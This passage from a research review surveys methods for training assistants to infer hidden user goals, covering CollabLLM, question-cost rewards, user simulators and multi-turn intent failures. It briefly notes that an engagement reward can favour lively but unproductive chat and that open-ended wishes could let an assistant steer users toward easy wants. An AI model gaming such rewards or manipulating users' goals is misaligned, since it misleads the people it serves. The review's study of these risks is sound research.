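Wu and colleagues report that task performance improved by 18.5% on average, relative to the low scores in the middle column. The absolute gains were between 1.8 and 4 points. Engagement rose much more, as expected when it is part of the reward.

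The trained model also asked for clarification more often on new material, including when it didn't need to. On questions about short texts, it asked in 53% of ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the ordinary model, and in 28% of clear cases, compared with 10%.

In the study with real users, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. Compared with people who used the ordinary model, those who used the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% sooner. About 57% of them rated the finished document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39% of those who used the ordinary model. One participant complained that the ordinary model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Another had to repeat information to the trained assistant.

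CollabLLM is close to an assistance game because the user has a fixed hidden goal and much of the reward depends on it. The exception is the engagement score, which can reward the assistant for a lively conversation that brings the user no closer to the goal.

### Charging for questions and words

Berant and colleagues instead make the assistant pay for each question. Their users ask things like how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. The assistant can guess, answer for several meanings, or ask which one the user intends. Its reward is

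$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \times \text{questions} - \beta \times \text{words in the answer}$$

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and the assistant's instructions give the values of α and β. If a question would raise expected accuracy by 10 points, it is worth asking when α is 2 but not when α is 20. If covering a second meaning takes 12 extra words and brings the same gain, it is worthwhile when β is 0.7, because the penalty for the words is 8.4 points, but not when β is 5, because the penalty is 60 points.

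Berant and colleagues sampled many conversations about each question and found the sequence of choices that earned the most on average across the question's possible meanings. They then fine-tuned the assistant on the best conversations that followed this sequence. Training on the highest-scoring conversations overall would have taught the assistant to guess rather than ask, because a lucky guess scores higher than a careful question. Averaging over meanings corresponds to averaging over θ in the definition of J.

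They compared the trained model, Gemma 2 9B, with two stronger models that received the same instructions but no training. Accuracy and reward in the table are for ambiguous questions:

| | Accuracy | Reward | Asks when α = 0 | When α = 2 | When α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0 | −15.4 | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.6 | −19.9 | 34% | 30% | 22% |
| Trained Gemma 2 9B | 19.9 | 6.6 | 55% | 43% | 18% |

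The Gemini models could give more correct answers, but they lost too many points in giving them. Gemini 2.5 Flash even asked questions more often as the penalty for asking rose. Gemini 3 Flash adjusted in the right direction, but it still covered several meanings 58% of the time when the penalty was 5 points per word. The trained model could also have done better, since choosing the best sequence with hindsight would have earned 15.8.

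This is a small assistance game, and the training approximates a best response in it. But its user is less helpful than the user in the theory, because Berant and colleagues told the simulator not to reveal the intended meaning when answering a question. A user who shared the assistant's reward would state that meaning. The assistant could also ask only one question, and these results come from simulated users.

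Another method rewards each question separately. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a frozen language model estimates the probability of the right answer with and without the user's reply, and the assistant earns a bonus if the reply raised it. Asking whether the price list is for a report or a slide would earn nothing, because the reply wouldn't make the right conversion more probable. The bonus doesn't account for the user's effort in replying, though another term in the reward depends on whether the assistant asked for clarification at all.

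### Users who discover what they want

Kim and colleagues simulate users who, unlike the users in these games, don't know from the start what they want. Each user has a tree of wishes that runs from general to specific, such as a poem about an animal, then a pet, then a cat. A user who has discovered only "an animal" can't answer "What kind of pet?", but a draft about a dog may lead them to realise that they want a pet. The assistant earns 1 point for each wish it helps the user discover and loses at most 1 point for a long reply.

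The tree stays the same throughout the conversation, so the assistant can reveal the user's wishes but can't create new ones. This removes the incentive to talk users into wanting things that are easy to supply. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may start with no direction in mind, which would give the assistant more influence over what they come to want.

In creative writing, the best version of the trained Qwen3-8B scored 45% for discovery, compared with 39% for the same model with suitable instructions. The finished pieces satisfied 34% of the most specific wishes, up from 31%. CollabLLM scored slightly below the ordinary model it came from, because it mostly asked questions that these users couldn't answer. The simulator's design makes such questions fail, so this comparison favours the new assistant. But the new assistant did at least as well as CollabLLM when tested with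 CollabLLM's own simulated users.

The evidence for the trained assistant was weaker with real users. Seventy-five people wrote a story, poem or essay, and 84% of those with the trained assistant rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for the model with instructions. If the three groups were the same size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. Some participants felt that the trained assistant had anticipated what they wanted, while others found its options overwhelming. Participants truly reversed a preference in only 4 of the 75 conversations, so the assumption that wishes only become more specific fits short writing tasks fairly well.

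This game differs from CIRL in that neither player fully knows θ at the start. It also rewards discovery instead of the quality of the finished work, so an assistant that raises the right possibilities could earn a high score even if it then writes a poor poem.

### Which simulated users prepare an assistant for real ones

Suh and colleagues tested user simulators by training copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with the same judges and learning method, changing only the program that played the user. Some simulators were language models told to act like a person, and another was a language model fine-tuned on what real people had written to chatbots.

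The first two columns of results show average scores out of 100 in conversations with the basic role-player and with a simulator fine-tuned on a separate set of real chats that no assistant had practised with. The last column shows the share of requirements that each assistant met on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users.

| What the assistant practised with | With the role-player | With the unfamiliar simulator | WildBench |
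|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.5 | 61.1 | 51.1% |
| Basic role-player | 88.5 | 73.0 | 53.6% |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 87.6 | 74.7 | 56.6% |
| Role-player with varied personalities | 87.6 | 76.8 | 57.7% |
| Simulator fine-tuned on real chats | 88.7 | 82.8 | 61.5% |

They then asked 283 people to write something with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. Training with the basic role-player had raised an assistant's score with that role-player by 20 points, but people preferred this assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% of those with the assistant trained with the role-player. Role-playing models tend to be cooperative and write well-organised messages, so training with them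 rarely exposes an assistant to a confusing or impatient user.

Larger fine-tuned simulators produced better assistants, but larger role-players brought no significant gain. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without sounding more like a real user. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing and was not significant in mathematics and coding, which suggests that training with simulated users improved how the assistant dealt with people more than how well it solved problems.

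This experiment includes the main parts of the recipe, since the simulator and the judges know the intent and the assistant doesn't. But a language model wrote each intent by summarising a real conversation. The intent therefore leaves out anything the user wanted but never mentioned, so the judges can't penalise an assistant for failing to uncover it. The human study also covered only writing tasks and one small assistant.

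CollabLLM was trained with a role-player and real users still liked it, so role-players can be useful. Its training also used a reference article or solution for each task, which may have provided a more reliable signal than the judges' scores.

### Requests that unfold over several messages

Tests of existing models show how much training might improve them. Laban and colleagues (2025) found that, across six kinds of task, models did 39% worse on average when users revealed a task bit by bit than when they stated it all at once. They called this getting "lost in conversation" and attributed it to models making assumptions too early and sticking to them.

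Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame the drop on a failure to infer the user's intent. They split the chance of a given response r into two parts:

$$P(r \mid \text{conversation}) = \sum_\theta P(r \mid \theta)\, P(\theta \mid \text{conversation})$$

The first factor is the model's ability to carry out a known task, and the second is its ability to work out what the task is. To improve the second, they added a mediator, a language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the assistant sees it. Another model wrote the mediator's rules by comparing failed conversations with successful single requests. One such rule was to assume that users are dissatisfied with an earlier answer unless they have approved it. These are average scores on coding, database, tool-use and mathematics tasks:

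| | Whole task at once | Bit by bit | Bit by bit, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

Forgetting explains little of the drop. With GPT-4o-mini, retrieving earlier facts with a memory system raised the score only from 53.6 to 56.5, and summarizing the conversation raised it to 54.7. Restating what the user wanted helped far more.

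Liu and colleagues also argue that users leave out information that no model can recover, so larger models can't solve the problem. Their own results count against this, because the simulated user gradually supplies every part of the original task, and the mediator works from the same transcript with only some general rules to help. Much of the necessary information must therefore be in the conversation, where a better assistant could use it without a mediator. The mediator's rules came from the same kind of simulated user that the test used, so they may not suit people with other habits.

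Gholami and colleagues examine what happens after the first answer. In one of their 2,620 problems, the user has heard about a "big game coming up soon" and wants to know when it is. The assistant has to find out that the user means the Los Angeles Lakers in October, choose among 48 tool functions, and then handle two follow-up requests. Four of the nine models had these success rates:

| | First request | First follow-up | Second follow-up | All three |
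|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.1% | 64.8% | 64.8% | 37.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.5% | 65.5% | 63.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6% | 55.9% | 55.5% | 26.0% |

All nine models did worse on both follow-ups than on the first request, but part of the decline may come from the scoring. The judge receives only the tool results for the current request, so it may fail an assistant for correctly reusing something found earlier. Gholami and colleagues don't know how much this affects the figures. The test omits the strongest models of late 2026.

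Training can help an assistant find out what the user wants, which is the first part of such conversations. Dai and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning with their ranking reward. The model got better at identifying the user's real task but still did worse than people.

### Whether the assistant needs an explicit belief

The assistant's belief depends only on its prior, its user model and what has happened so far. A network that has learned to give the best reply to every transcript would therefore act on the right belief without writing down a probability. The practical question is whether ordinary training comes close to producing such a network.

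Ma and colleagues argue that language-model assistants make confident assumptions early because they don't reliably keep track of what they don't know about the user's wishes. The mediator's success supports inferring intent in a separate step, at least for the models that Liu and colleagues tested. Dai and colleagues found that larger models within a family ranked the right task higher, but their confidence didn't become consistently more accurate. An explicit belief is also easier to reuse when the stakes change. An assistant that is 70% sure of the currency can use the same estimate to decide to show the user a draft but ask before sending the list to a customer.

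However, Suh and colleagues and Berant and colleagues both trained assistants that improved without any list of possible intents. Berant and colleagues' assistant asked about 40% of ambiguous questions, close to the 36% that would have been best with hindsight, and it adjusted to penalties for asking that weren't in its training. Gemini 3 Flash responded sensibly to these penalties without special training, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did not, so some of this skill may come with more capable models. GOOD's results showed that a written list can also do harm when the right intent is missing from it.

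Predicting the goal explicitly helped AssistanceZero learn where PPO failed, but once trained, the assistant did just as well when it followed its learned policy directly instead of searching ahead. These results suggest a compromise in which a language model could predict the hidden task during training, when the answer is available, and then reply without listing possibilities. Testing this would require training two copies of a model on the same conversations, with only one having to predict the task. None of these experiments made that comparison.

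*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant trained without inferring a reward. The paper argues that training on an inferred reward often encourages assistants to complete tasks alone when they should leave important decisions to the user. Its assistant instead learns from existing text to increase the user's power to bring about the changes they want. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted a larger share of them. This approach suits someone who wants to make the main decisions, such as a programmer choosing how to structure a program. It offers less to a user who wants the whole job done, such as converting a price list, because keeping the choice of currency open leaves the job unfinished.
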